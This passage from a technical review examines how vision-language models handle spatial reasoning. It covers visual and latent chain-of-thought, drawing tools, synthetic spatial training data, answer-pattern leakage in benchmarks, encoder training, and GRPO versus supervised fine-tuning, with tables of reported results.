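| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 53.0 |

The gains were 11 mazes and 2 mazes. On 200 larger mazes of a size not in the training data, Gemma3 improved from 8% to 10%, or four more mazes. Training the connector between the encoder and the language model mattered far more than the sketches. With the connector frozen, Gemma3 scored 9.4% and often confused left with right.

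Gemma3 drew a valid route in 75.6% of mazes but gave a fully correct answer in 72.2%, so in some cases the sketch was right and the written answer was wrong. Similarly, Molmo-7B-D wrote a true relation and then gave an answer that contradicted it.

Qin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, give the hidden states a more specific content. Their model writes about 20 special tokens during its reasoning, and each group learns to reproduce the output of a specialist model:

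| Tokens | What they learn to reproduce |
|---|---|
| 8 | Outlines of objects, from SAM |
| 4 | A depth map, from Depth Anything V2 |
| 4 | Edges, from PIDINet |
| 4 | General image features, from DINOv2 |

For depth, training compares each token *T*ᵢ with the specialist's features *F*ᵢ at every image position to produce a map softmax(*T*ᵢ · *F*ᵢᵀ). The average of the four maps is trained to match the specialist's depth map. The total loss adds these reconstruction errors to the usual text error. The specialists are needed only in training, so the method moves some of their knowledge into the VLM.

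Qin and colleagues report a gain of 5.5% on CV-Bench over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including 14.0% on depth. They compare against the base model before any of this training, so the result does not separate the effect of the visual tokens from that of further training. The baseline is also low, at 72.8% on the depth questions against Zhang's 85.0%. If the gain is in percentage points, the trained model reached about 87%, only slightly above Zhang's figure.

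### Learning to draw

A model can also learn to draw through reinforcement learning. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models with Interwoven Thinking and Visual Drawing*, trained a model called ViLaSR to draw boxes and lines on images. For each mark, the model specifies the image, the coordinates and a label. Simple code then adds the mark and returns the marked image as a new input. The model can draw on any earlier image, including ones it has already marked, so in a video it can mark the same object in several frames.

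No specialist decides where the boxes go. This avoids the errors of an outside detector, but a box can only be as accurate as the model's own sense of where the object is. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned the basic operations from synthetic examples.
2. It generated its own solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct and in which the model revised an earlier step. They used these for further training.
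3. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the required format.

The reward was

*S* = 𝟙(*S*_correct > β) × (*S*_correct + *S*_format)

The first factor is 1 if the answer's score exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, which stops the model from earning a reward for tidy formatting when its answer is wrong. For numerical questions, *S*_correct gives partial credit for close estimates, as VSI-Bench does.

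ViLaSR improved on earlier methods by an average of 18.4% on five benchmarks covering mazes, single images, videos and several views of a scene. The ablations that Wu and colleagues emphasize remove training stages. They report that the second stage doubled how often the model corrected itself, and that reinforcement learning greatly improved its first attempt at a question relative to repeated attempts. These tests show that the training mattered, but not that the drawn boxes and lines did, because a model trained on the same questions with text alone might also have improved. The reward also covers only the answer and the format, not whether the boxes are in the right place.

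Other projects extend this kind of training to more tools. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built VISTA-Gym (unrelated to VISTA), a training environment that combines seven kinds of task from thirteen datasets with a common interface for visual tools. Researchers have separately tested whether trained models use what their tools return by removing the images.

### Removing the picture

*Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) reports the most direct test of generated pictures. It uses ThinkMorph, a model that generates an image as part of its reasoning. ThinkMorph does this by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, 49 for a full picture. The paper replaces the full picture with a rougher draft, a gray image, a copy of the input or nothing, and measures the effect on four benchmarks.

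| What the model received | VSP (planning a route) (%) | VisPuzzle (%) | BLINK jigsaw (%) | MMVP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own full picture | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| Draft after 8 steps | 69.7 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Draft after 4 steps | 57.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 81.3 |
| Draft after 1 step | 39.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| No picture | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Gray image | 23.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
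| Copy of the input image | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |

On the planning task, removing the picture lowered the score by 48 points, and neither a gray image nor a copy of the input could replace it, so the model was using what the picture showed. A rough sketch was enough, since a draft after eight steps did almost as well as the full picture.

On the other three benchmarks, the model gave the same answer without the picture at least 95% of the time. On V\*Bench, accuracy even rose from 58.1% to 64.9% when the picture was missing.

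The planning result does not prove that pictures are better than words for planning, because ThinkMorph had learned to solve such tasks with a picture and may not have learned to solve them without one. Comparisons with text-trained versions of the same model are fairer, and in those the difference on mazes was small. Text CoT slightly beat MVoT, and latent sketches added at most 2.2 points.

*SelfThinker* (2026) also tests ThinkMorph on 1,092 visual-search questions with helper images that had passed a check. Removing the helper images lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points. The paper's newly trained models scored 99.0% with the images and 98.9% without them, so any benefit from helper images must have come during training.

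Crops have a similar problem. DeepEyes is an open model that can enlarge part of an image with a tool. When asked the color of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green and chose an option before requesting the crop. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), DeepEyes had settled on its final answer before seeing the crop in 83.7% of cases, which is another form of text lock-in. Two similar models, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, inferred an answer before the first crop on only 21.8% and 8.2% of questions. But Pixel-Reasoner still often answered as if the target were visible when the crop did not contain it, so early answers are not the only cause of the problem.

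*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that changing the images in the reasoning of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had a much smaller effect on whether their answers were correct than changing the text.

Such tests can give misleading results if a researcher swaps the images in a finished piece of reasoning, because the later sentences still describe the original images and the model can answer from those. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) therefore proposes corrupting each image as the tool returns it, while the model is still reasoning, so that no later sentence can repeat information from a clean image.

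Hidden visual states, or latents, have fared worst. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four models that reason with latents and replaced the latents with uninformative tokens in several ways. For every model, at least one replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also concludes that latent tokens hardly help. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) saved a model's latents while it could see the image, then removed the image and inserted the saved latents. In a test with 58 samples, they restored only a small part of the lost accuracy.

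Training can make a model's latent tokens carry information about the image. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that, during one stage of training, could access the image only through its latent tokens. A control model with the same extra tokens skipped that stage, and it scored 79.51% both with and without them. When both models had to answer using only the latents, the control scored 43.44%, about the same as guessing, while the model trained with that stage scored 70.49%. The control's results suggest that a model will ignore such tokens if it can get the same information more easily from the image itself.

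### Reading what a tool returns

Even an accurate picture is useful only if the model can interpret it. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tests this with mental rotation. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three other stacks, and the model must find the one that is not a rotation of the first. People score about 79%, and guessing gives 33%.

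In one experiment, GPT-5.2 had a tool that held exact 3D models of the stacks. The model could use it to turn a stack by a chosen angle and see the result, with no limit on the number of turns. The tool did all the rotating, so the model only had to decide how to turn each stack and compare the pictures.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without the tool | 50.0 |
| With the tool, free rotation | 50 to 62.5 |
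| With the tool, instructed to view a full turn | 52.5 |
| With a command that returns every stack to a standard position | 85 to 97.5 |

The last row shows that the model could compare two stacks once they were lined up, but had difficulty lining them up. It mostly used the tool to look at each stack from several sides, then reasoned in words about how many cubes the stack had and where they were. GPT-5.4 did no better, scoring 45% to 52%.

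Hayashi and Hirata then tested smaller steps. Given two views of an object 15 degrees apart, GPT-5.2 identified the correct rotation for one of six directions. When the object had turned down, the model output "up" because the top was visible. When the task was to turn an object until it matched a target view, the model succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a specialist network trained to estimate camera positions, predicted the right rotation in 41 of the 80.

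The test has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points, and the models are now several versions old. GPT-6 Astra solved most of Ding and colleagues' interactive puzzles, though those are different tasks. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that a model can misread a correct picture supplied by a tool, as does the finding that depth maps helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4 Turbo.

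## Training on data rich in spatial information

Captions, maps and sketches change what a model does with an image but don't improve its ability to read the image. Researchers have also tried to improve that ability by training models on large sets of questions about position, depth and distance. This training can raise scores by 20 points or more on tests that resemble the training data, but gains on other tests are usually much smaller. Part of the improvement can also come from the model learning which answers are common.

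### What captions leave out

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SpatialVLM* that VLMs reason poorly about space because their training data contains little spatial information, rather than because of their architecture. Web captions seldom contain even common spatial prepositions, and distances in meters are probably rarer still. Someone who captions a picture "a girl in a purple shirt with a birthday cake" has no reason to add that the cake is half a meter from the girl, because anyone looking at the picture can see roughly how far apart they are.

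One evaluation gave several models 215 questions about distances and sizes in photographs. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, answered 1.0% of them with a number and often explained that the image had no precise references for measurement. Other models sometimes replied "No" when asked whether they could tell the distance between two objects.

The architecture may matter too. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that CLIP-type encoders favor the overall meaning of an image over its local structure, and that more spatial information is lost on the way to the language model. It reports gains on several spatial benchmarks from using other encoders in LLaVA, along with a position code that preserves the image's rows and columns. If the encoder discards a detail, training on more questions about that detail will help only if the training also changes the encoder.

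### Building questions from photographs

Hand-labeling millions of photographs with distances would be very expensive, so Chen and colleagues had existing vision models do it. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. A classifier discards images without a real scene, such as product photos and screenshots.
2. Other models find the objects, mark their pixels and write a description of one to six words for each, such as "cake shaped like a house".
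3. A depth model estimates how many meters each pixel is from the camera.
4. The system turns the pixels into points in 3D space. It then finds a flat surface, such as a floor or tabletop, and rotates the coordinates so that "above" means above in the room, even if the camera was tilted.
5. It rewrites or drops descriptions that could fit more than one object.
6. It computes a relation between two objects and inserts the result into a template, such as "How far is [A] from [B]?" and "It's [distance]."

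Step 4 uses camera geometry. Suppose a pixel is *u* columns to the right of the image's center and *v* rows below it, its depth is *Z* meters, and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels. The point it shows is then *X* = *uZ*/*f* meters to the right of the camera's line of sight and *Y* = *vZ*/*f* meters below it.

For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a cup 200 pixels left of center at a depth of 2 meters is 0.4 meters to the left, and a box 300 pixels right of center at a depth of 3 meters is 0.9 meters to the right. If both are at the same height, they are √(1.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.6 meters apart. If the depth model places the box at 3.6 meters instead of 3, the distance becomes 2.2 meters, so a 20% error in one depth estimate makes the training answer about a third too large.

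Chen and colleagues wrote about 20 question templates and 10 answer templates for each of 38 types of question. They used 10 million images to generate 2 billion question-answer pairs. Half of the questions are qualitative, such as which object is farther left, and half are quantitative. A follow-up, *SpatialRGPT* (2024), lets the user mark a region of the image instead of naming an object, which avoids the confusion that similar objects cause in step 5.

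### What the generated questions taught

Chen and colleagues trained SpatialVLM on a mixture in which spatial questions made up 5% of the tokens. They compared it with PaLM 2-E, which has the same architecture and training procedure but was not trained on the spatial data. People wrote and answered the test questions, of which 331 required a judgment and 215 required a quantity.

| Model | Judgments correct (%) | Gave a number (%) | Number between half and twice the true value (%) |
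|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 68.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.3 | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| PaLM 2-E | 50.4 | 88.8 | 33.9 |
| SpatialVLM | 75.2 | 99.0 | 37.2 |

Training on spatial data raised accuracy on questions with two possible answers by 24.8 points over PaLM 2-E, which did about as well as guessing. The model trained on this data beat LLaVA-1.5, which had no such data, by only 3.9 points, or 13 questions.

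SpatialVLM's gain on quantitative questions came mostly from giving a number more often than PaLM 2-E did. About 38% of the numbers from each model fell within the accepted range, so training on two billion examples did not clearly make SpatialVLM's stated distances more accurate.

Errors in the depth model may be one cause, since SpatialVLM did best at 1 to 10 meters, the distances at which its depth model is reliable. But random errors matter less than the cup-and-box example might suggest. When Chen and colleagues started from accurate measurements of objects within a meter of a robot and added increasing random noise, the share of answers within range stayed between 56% and 61%. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, while a depth model's consistent errors would not.

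They also tested whether the image encoder limits what the model can learn. Training the encoder as well, instead of keeping it frozen, raised the share of estimates within 10% of the true value from 5.6% to 8.4%. The gain is only about six questions, but its direction is consistent with the frozen encoder having lost fine spatial detail.

### Questions from simulated rooms

A simulator records the exact position of every object, so no depth model is needed. *SAT* (Ray, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used more than 20,000 simulated indoor scenes to generate 175,000 questions. Of these, 127,000 concern a single still scene and ask about left and right, depth order, relative distance or the number of objects. The other 48,000 involve movement or another viewpoint. They ask, for example, which way the camera turned, or whether the sofa would be on the left of someone standing at a marked point.

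They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on these questions and, for comparison, on two sets of questions about real photographs. One set imitated SpatialVLM with labels from a depth model, and the other used human-labeled relations.

| Added training data | Questions | CV-Bench (%) | CV-Bench depth order (%) | BLINK, three spatial tasks (%) | SAT real-image test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 41.6 |
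| Photographs, labels from a depth model | 225,000 | 54.5 | 41.2 | 53.1 | 45.1 |
| Photographs, labels from people | 200,000 | 55.9 | 54.3 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Simulation, still scenes | 127,000 | 66.4 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Simulation, with movement | 175,000 | 75.6 | 80.7 | 64.6 | 54.9 |

Training on simulated rooms improved the model's performance on real photographs more than training on real photographs did. Ray and colleagues attribute the drop in depth accuracy in the second row to labeling errors. For example, part of a lake may lie in front of a tree while most of it lies behind. They built the dataset for that row themselves with simple filters because SpatialVLM's data was not easily available, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full SpatialVLM pipeline would have done.

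Training on the questions about movement also improved answers about still scenes, by 9.2 points on CV-Bench. Gains from still-scene questions leveled off as Ray and colleagues added more of them, but gains from the mixed set continued.

The 24-point gain on CV-Bench overstates what the model learned, for two reasons. Ray and colleagues modeled their still-scene questions on existing benchmarks and covered the same four skills as CV-Bench. The untrained model also scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, on CV-Bench's two-option left/right and relative-distance questions, so training could hardly have lowered its scores on them. On the real-image test, which also has two options, the trained model scored 54.9%, only slightly better than guessing.

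Results were mixed on questions unlike those in the training data. LLaVA-1.5 gained 2.8 points on BLINK's relation questions, which include relations such as "surrounding" that the simulator never produced. It lost 0.7 points on BLINK's camera-movement questions. The video model LLaVA-Video-7B improved from 65.2% to 78.4% on CV-Bench but only from 37.9% to 40.4% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a general test of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 78.6% to 71.8%, although it held steady or improved on two similar tests.

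### Larger collections and video

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, tested whether enough training data alone could give models spatial understanding of video. They trained a family of video models on VSI-590K, a dataset they built from about 590,000 spatial questions on images and videos. The models gained more than 30 points on VSI-Bench and kept their general abilities.

The team, which includes several of VSI-Bench's creators, also built two harder tests from long videos. In one, an image editor adds an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four frames of a walk through a home. The researchers join this clip to other home tours to make a video of up to four hours, and the model must recall, in order, where the object appeared. In the other, the model counts one type of object across many rooms. Cambrian-S did poorly on both, and Yang and colleagues conclude that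 more data alone is not enough.

*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) disputes what these tests measure. An image encoder that processed each frame separately, with no language model and no memory, solved the recall test almost perfectly. The paper also criticizes Yang and colleagues' method for improving counting, which splits the video wherever the model predicts the next frame poorly. The method works largely because the test videos never return to a room. If the same ten-minute video plays five times, the number of different objects stays the same, so a model that recognized the rooms would not change its count.

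Smaller datasets can also give large gains. *SpatialLadder* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 26,610 examples, first to locate objects, then to answer spatial questions, and finally with reinforcement learning on harder problems. The model improved on its base model by an average of 23.4% on spatial benchmarks, but by only 7.2% on kinds of benchmark it had not been trained for.

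### Gains that stay close to the training data

Counting shows how uneven the improvement can be. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SpaceQwen2.5-VL-3B, a version tuned on questions from a SpatialVLM-style pipeline.

| Counting test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%) | SpaceQwen2.5-VL-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 21.05 | 64.21 |
| SAT | 70.49 | 76.60 |
| Pixmo-Count (photographs) | 44.81 | 45.37 |
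| CLEVR (simple 3D shapes) | 81.10 | 79.46 |

They suggest that the base model's encoder can find objects but has trouble separating those that touch or overlap, and that training on spatial data with object outlines corrects this. If so, the tuned model should also count better on Pixmo-Count, but it gained only half a point there. The 43-point jump on CV-Bench more likely reflects the base model's low starting score of 21.05%, slightly below the 23% expected from guessing. Since the base model counts correctly 45% of the time on other photographs, it probably failed on CV-Bench because of the answer format, which tuning may have fixed.

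Fine-tuning in Weng and colleagues' study followed the same pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic tasks that combined several skills, using ten trials of each task. The same program generated the training and test tasks, but the two sets did not overlap. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Test | Untrained (%) | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
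|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, perception | 44.33 | +17.00 | +26.33 | +34.33 |
| Category, perception | 83.67 | +2.00 | +2.67 | +6.00 |
| Location, hardest combined tasks | 29.33 | +9.67 | +36.67 | +44.33 |
| Category, easiest combined tasks | 60.00 | −11.33 | −9.33 | +8.00 |
| MMBench (general image questions) | 82.85 | +0.56 | +0.78 | +0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 34.36 | −0.66 | −0.53 | +0.58 |

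The image encoder stayed fixed during this training, so the gains on location came from the connector and the language model. This supports the view that the encoder already recorded which corner an object was in and the rest of the model failed to use it. Having the untrained model caption its images first raised location perception by 28.67 points, a larger gain than 10,000 training trials produced.

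The flat score on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence that spatial skill fails to transfer, because the test mostly requires specialized knowledge. Spatial questions about natural photographs would test transfer better.

Guo and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that spatial training improves general reasoning. They ran several specialized models on SiT-Bench, where all the scenes are in text.

| Specialized model | Score (%) | General model of the same size | Score (%) |
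|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Qwen-3B | 27.26 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.54 |
| SpaceThinker-3B | 33.83 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 42.13 | Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking off | 42.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 42.13 | Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking on | 45.66 |

Space-Qwen-3B, apparently the model that did so well on CV-Bench counting, scored no better than the 27.30% expected from guessing. It scored 44.44% on one group of everyday questions, compared with 91.85% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Guo and colleagues suggest that template questions are too narrow, or that the models forgot general language skills during training. The drop on easy questions fits the second explanation.

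SiT-Bench contains no images, so it can't measure whether training on spatial data improves a model's visual perception. Such training mainly teaches a model to extract facts from images, and there is little reason to expect that to help with text-only problems.

### Answering without the image

A model can also improve on a spatial benchmark by learning patterns in its questions and answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports many such patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases in none of 42.

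Researchers measured how much a model could gain from patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers by using a language model that received only the text. They split the questions into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but by 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the image.

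This is an audit of the benchmark, since a model being tested would not normally have seen any of its answers. But training data made with the same templates can contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, written with VSI-Bench's templates, and tested it with and without the video. They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to guess and repeated the test.

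| Test | Training | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Before | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench | After | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Reduced VSI-Bench | Before | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Reduced VSI-Bench | After | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the full benchmark, training raised the score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Testing only with the video, as is usual, would have made the gain look like a large improvement in spatial understanding.

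The two gains can overlap, so this doesn't prove that the trained model ignored the video. If the text gives an answer away, even a model that sees well has little room to show it. On the reduced benchmark, the gain was 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without, so about a third of the improvement depended on seeing the room. (Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points.)

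Cambrian-S relies more on the video. It scored 19.2 points higher with the video than without it on the full benchmark, and 26.0 points higher on the reduced one. Its 30-point gain is therefore better evidence of spatial learning than LLaVA-Video's, though some of it probably also comes from answer patterns.

The same question applies to the gains on CV-Bench. Simulated homes also have books and bookcases, so a model trained on them could learn that books are usually nearer. Ray and colleagues' results would be more convincing if they included the trained model's score when tested without images.

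### Training the image encoder

Testing the encoder directly avoids the problem of answer patterns, because these tests contain no questions. *SpatialBoost* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder with spatial data and then checks whether its vectors contain more information about depth.

They first extract a 3D scene from each image with depth and segmentation models, much as SpatialVLM does. Then they write a 12-turn conversation about the scene. It starts with questions about the depth of single points, then covers the size and relative position of objects, and then the distances between objects, which depend on the earlier answers. It ends with two turns of general description.

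After aligning the encoder with a language model, they freeze the language model and train the encoder to make the correct answers more probable. Training the encoder freely could erase what it already knows, so they add a second attention layer next to each existing one and combine the two:

Attn_final(*x*) = *α* · Attn(*x*) + (1 − *α*) · Attn⁺(*x*)

The original layer, Attn, stays fixed. The new layer, Attn⁺, begins as an exact copy, so the output is the same at the start whatever the weight *α*. Training then changes the copy and *α*, so the new layer can add spatial information gradually.

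The depth test keeps the finished encoder frozen and trains only a linear layer to predict the depth of each part of a picture from the encoder's vectors. The table shows the depth error on indoor photographs (lower is better) and the accuracy at finding the object a sentence describes in a 3D scene.

| Encoder | Depth error, before → after | Finding a described object, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
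| OpenCLIP | 0.53 → 0.40 | 50.1 → 56.6 |
| SigLIPv2 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 51.4 → 56.8 |
| DINOv2 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 52.7 → 57.0 |
| DINOv3 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 56.2 → 61.1 |

All four encoders improved on both tests. OpenCLIP and SigLIPv2, which learned from captions, were still slightly worse at depth after the training than DINOv2 was before it. DINOv2 learned from images without text, which suggests that much of the problem begins with caption training. DINOv3's accuracy on image classification also rose, from 88.4% to 90.2%, so the added layers did not reduce its general knowledge.

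Better vectors may not lead to better answers, since a VLM can encode a spatial fact and still answer incorrectly. Jeon and colleagues did test question answering about 3D scenes, where DINOv3's score rose from 51.4 to 54.9. But that score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and an answer with "left" in place of "right" can still share most of them.

### Written reasoning in the training data

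Most of these datasets contain only questions and short answers. *SSR* (2025) criticizes SpatialVLM and SpatialRGPT for largely neglecting reasoning in language, and trains with written rationales instead. SpatialBoost's conversations also work through a scene step by step, but they train the encoder, which produces no text.

The few direct comparisons show that adding reasoning to the training data can help, depending on what the model has to write. In MindCube, it probably added about 3 points. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Anole-7B on grid puzzles, and written steps beat answers alone by more than 20 points on two tasks. Written steps did worse on the frozen lake task, where they had to give the position of every hole. Written reasoning isn't necessary for large gains, since Weng and colleagues trained only on final answers and still gained 34 points on location perception and 44 on the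 hardest combined location tasks.

Spatial training could make CoT more harmful while raising accuracy overall. In Zhang's analysis, the effect of CoT on two-option questions is close to the accuracy of the written relation minus the accuracy of the direct answer. Suppose training on short answers improves direct answers by 10 points and written relations by only 4. The model is then more accurate both with and without CoT, but CoT lowers its accuracy by 6 points more than before. Training that also teaches the model to write correct relations would avoid this.

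The closest available evidence comes from ViGoRL-Spatial, a model trained on SAT questions with written reasoning. In the tests by Kancheti and colleagues, it lost 1.84 points with its CoT prompt, while its base model lost 3.00. Several reasoning-tuned models without a spatial focus lost less than that, so the smaller loss probably comes from practice at reasoning and is weak evidence about the effect of the spatial data.

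Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the reasoning out of the VLM. A separate language model breaks a hard question into simple ones and sends each to SpatialVLM. In one example, a user asked whether three cans on a table roughly formed an isosceles triangle, with a tolerance of 0.1 meters. SpatialVLM estimated the distances between the cans as 0.4, 0.48 and 0.41 meters, and the language model concluded that they did, because the longest and shortest sides differed by less than the tolerance. SpatialVLM estimates each distance directly from the image, so it never has to reason from its own earlier text. But Chen and colleagues give only a few examples of this method and no accuracy figures, and a wrong distance could still lead to a wrong conclusion.

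## Training the reasoning and the answer to use the image

Spatial training data can help a model read a picture more accurately, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a false spatial relation in its reasoning and then following it. To improve the reasoning, several groups use reinforcement learning with extra rewards for reasoning that refers to the image. On most tests, this has added 2 to 3 points over rewarding only the final answer, though most of those tests cover mathematics and general image questions. Zhang trained the answer step, so that the model checks the picture again after writing its reasoning. In his small experiment, CoT no longer hurt performance, but it did not do better than direct answering.

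### How GRPO works

Most of these projects use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It needs questions with checkable answers but no worked solutions. For each question, the model samples a group of *G* responses, and a program gives each response *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group:

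*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

The standard deviation, std, measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The result, *Â*ᵢ, is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To keep each update small, GRPO limits how much changing a probability can improve the training objective in one step, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference version, usually the model before training.

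Suppose the question is "Is K behind F?", F really is in front, and the model samples four responses.

| Response | Relation it writes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F is in front of K (true) | Yes (right) | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | K is in front of F (false) | No (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | K is in front of F (false) | Yes (right) | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | F is in front of K (true) | No (wrong) | 0 | −1 |

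The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each advantage is +1 or −1. If only one response had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

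Ji and colleagues ran into the problem of equal rewards when they trained PaliGemma 2 3B on SAT, rewarding the model for answering without written reasoning. Their first version changed only two kinds of layer and raised the CV-Bench score by 2.6 points. In many groups all the responses earned the same reward, so only the penalty affected the model, pulling it back toward its state before this training. Their second version trained more layers and concentrated on questions where the responses earned different rewards. The table compares it with SFT on the same dataset.

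| Training | Counting (%) | Left/right, above/below (%) | Depth order (%) | Relative distance (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 14.8 | 52.2 |
| SFT | 65.1 | 80.9 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| GRPO, second version | 65.6 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 72.4 |

GRPO beat SFT by 5.6 points overall, mostly because of its lead on depth. The large gains on distance are less impressive, because the untrained model started far below chance and both trained models ended only about 10 points above chance.

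SFT beat GRPO, 84.2% to 81.3%, on another measure, which counts a question as solved if any of four sampled answers is right. But a model guessing at random between two options would score about 94% on this measure. SFT scored about 90% on the depth and distance questions by the same measure, so its lead may only show that its answers varied more.

Ji and colleagues then changed the wording of the test questions from "closer" to "farther" and left the images alone.

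| Training | Depth order: closer → farther (%) | Relative distance: closer → farther (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 → 59.0 | 14.8 → 5.8 |
| SFT | 61.7 → 56.3 | 59.5 → 47.5 |
| GRPO, second version | 76.3 → 70.5 | 62.7 → 59.5 |

They conclude that SFT memorized the wording of the training questions and that GRPO generalized better. The distance questions support this, since SFT lost 12.0 points and GRPO lost 3.2. On depth, however, SFT lost 5.3 points and GRPO lost 5.8, and GRPO stayed well ahead because it started higher. The comparison also involves one small model, with two attempts at GRPO and one SFT baseline.

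Other comparisons suggest that SFT does best on questions like its training data. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on SAT questions. On SAT, SFT on short answers scored 58.3% and GRPO with written reasoning scored 50.0%. On BLINK, the two were level, at 46.4% and 46.5%. On RoboSpatial, a set of 228 questions about real scenes, GRPO scored 69.7% and SFT 62.3%, but the margin of error on each score is about 6 points.

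SFT can also lower a model's scores when the training set is small. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,442 geometry solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model then scored lower than before on seven of eight tests of mathematics and general image understanding. GRPO on geometry problems raised its scores on seven of the eight.

### Whether the model needs to think

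Ji and colleagues' model improved without writing any reasoning, so reinforcement learning on images may not need a thinking step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied this question with image classification in *To Think or Not To Think*. Reinforcement learning with written thinking clearly beat SFT, and the improvement carried over to other datasets. They also trained a version without thinking, using a reward that checks only whether the answer equals the correct one.

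The no-thinking version can beat the thinking version on classification, especially in smaller models. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) therefore uses no-thinking training by default, prompting the model to output the answer directly. *To Think or Not to Think* also reports that models allowed to learn either approach ended up thinking or not thinking depending on their ability, and performed at least as well as both fixed versions.

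Wang et al. (2025), in *Think or Not?*, let a model decide whether to reason about each question. During SFT, they deleted the reasoning from randomly selected examples to teach the model that it could leave its thinking block empty. During reinforcement learning, the model gradually skipped more of the unnecessary reasoning, including on questions about CLEVR's simple 3D shapes and on geometry problems.

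*On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) is more favorable to thinking. It describes thinking as essential but finds that longer thinking does not always help, possibly because standard vision tasks involve more recognition than reasoning. A different project also called *Perception-R1* (2025) applies GRPO to locating and counting objects, which it treats as mostly single-step predictions.

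Some spatial questions, such as judging which of two shapes is in front, are closer to recognition, and others, such as combining several views of a room, are closer to reasoning. The benefits of CoT roughly follow this division, but the support is indirect because much of the evidence comes from classification and other recognition tasks.

### What a reward for the answer misses

In the four-response example, response 3 contained a false relation and an error in applying it, but its answer was right. A reward for the answer alone gives response 3 the same advantage as response 1, which was right throughout. Training with this reward also makes response 4 less probable, even though its relation was true.

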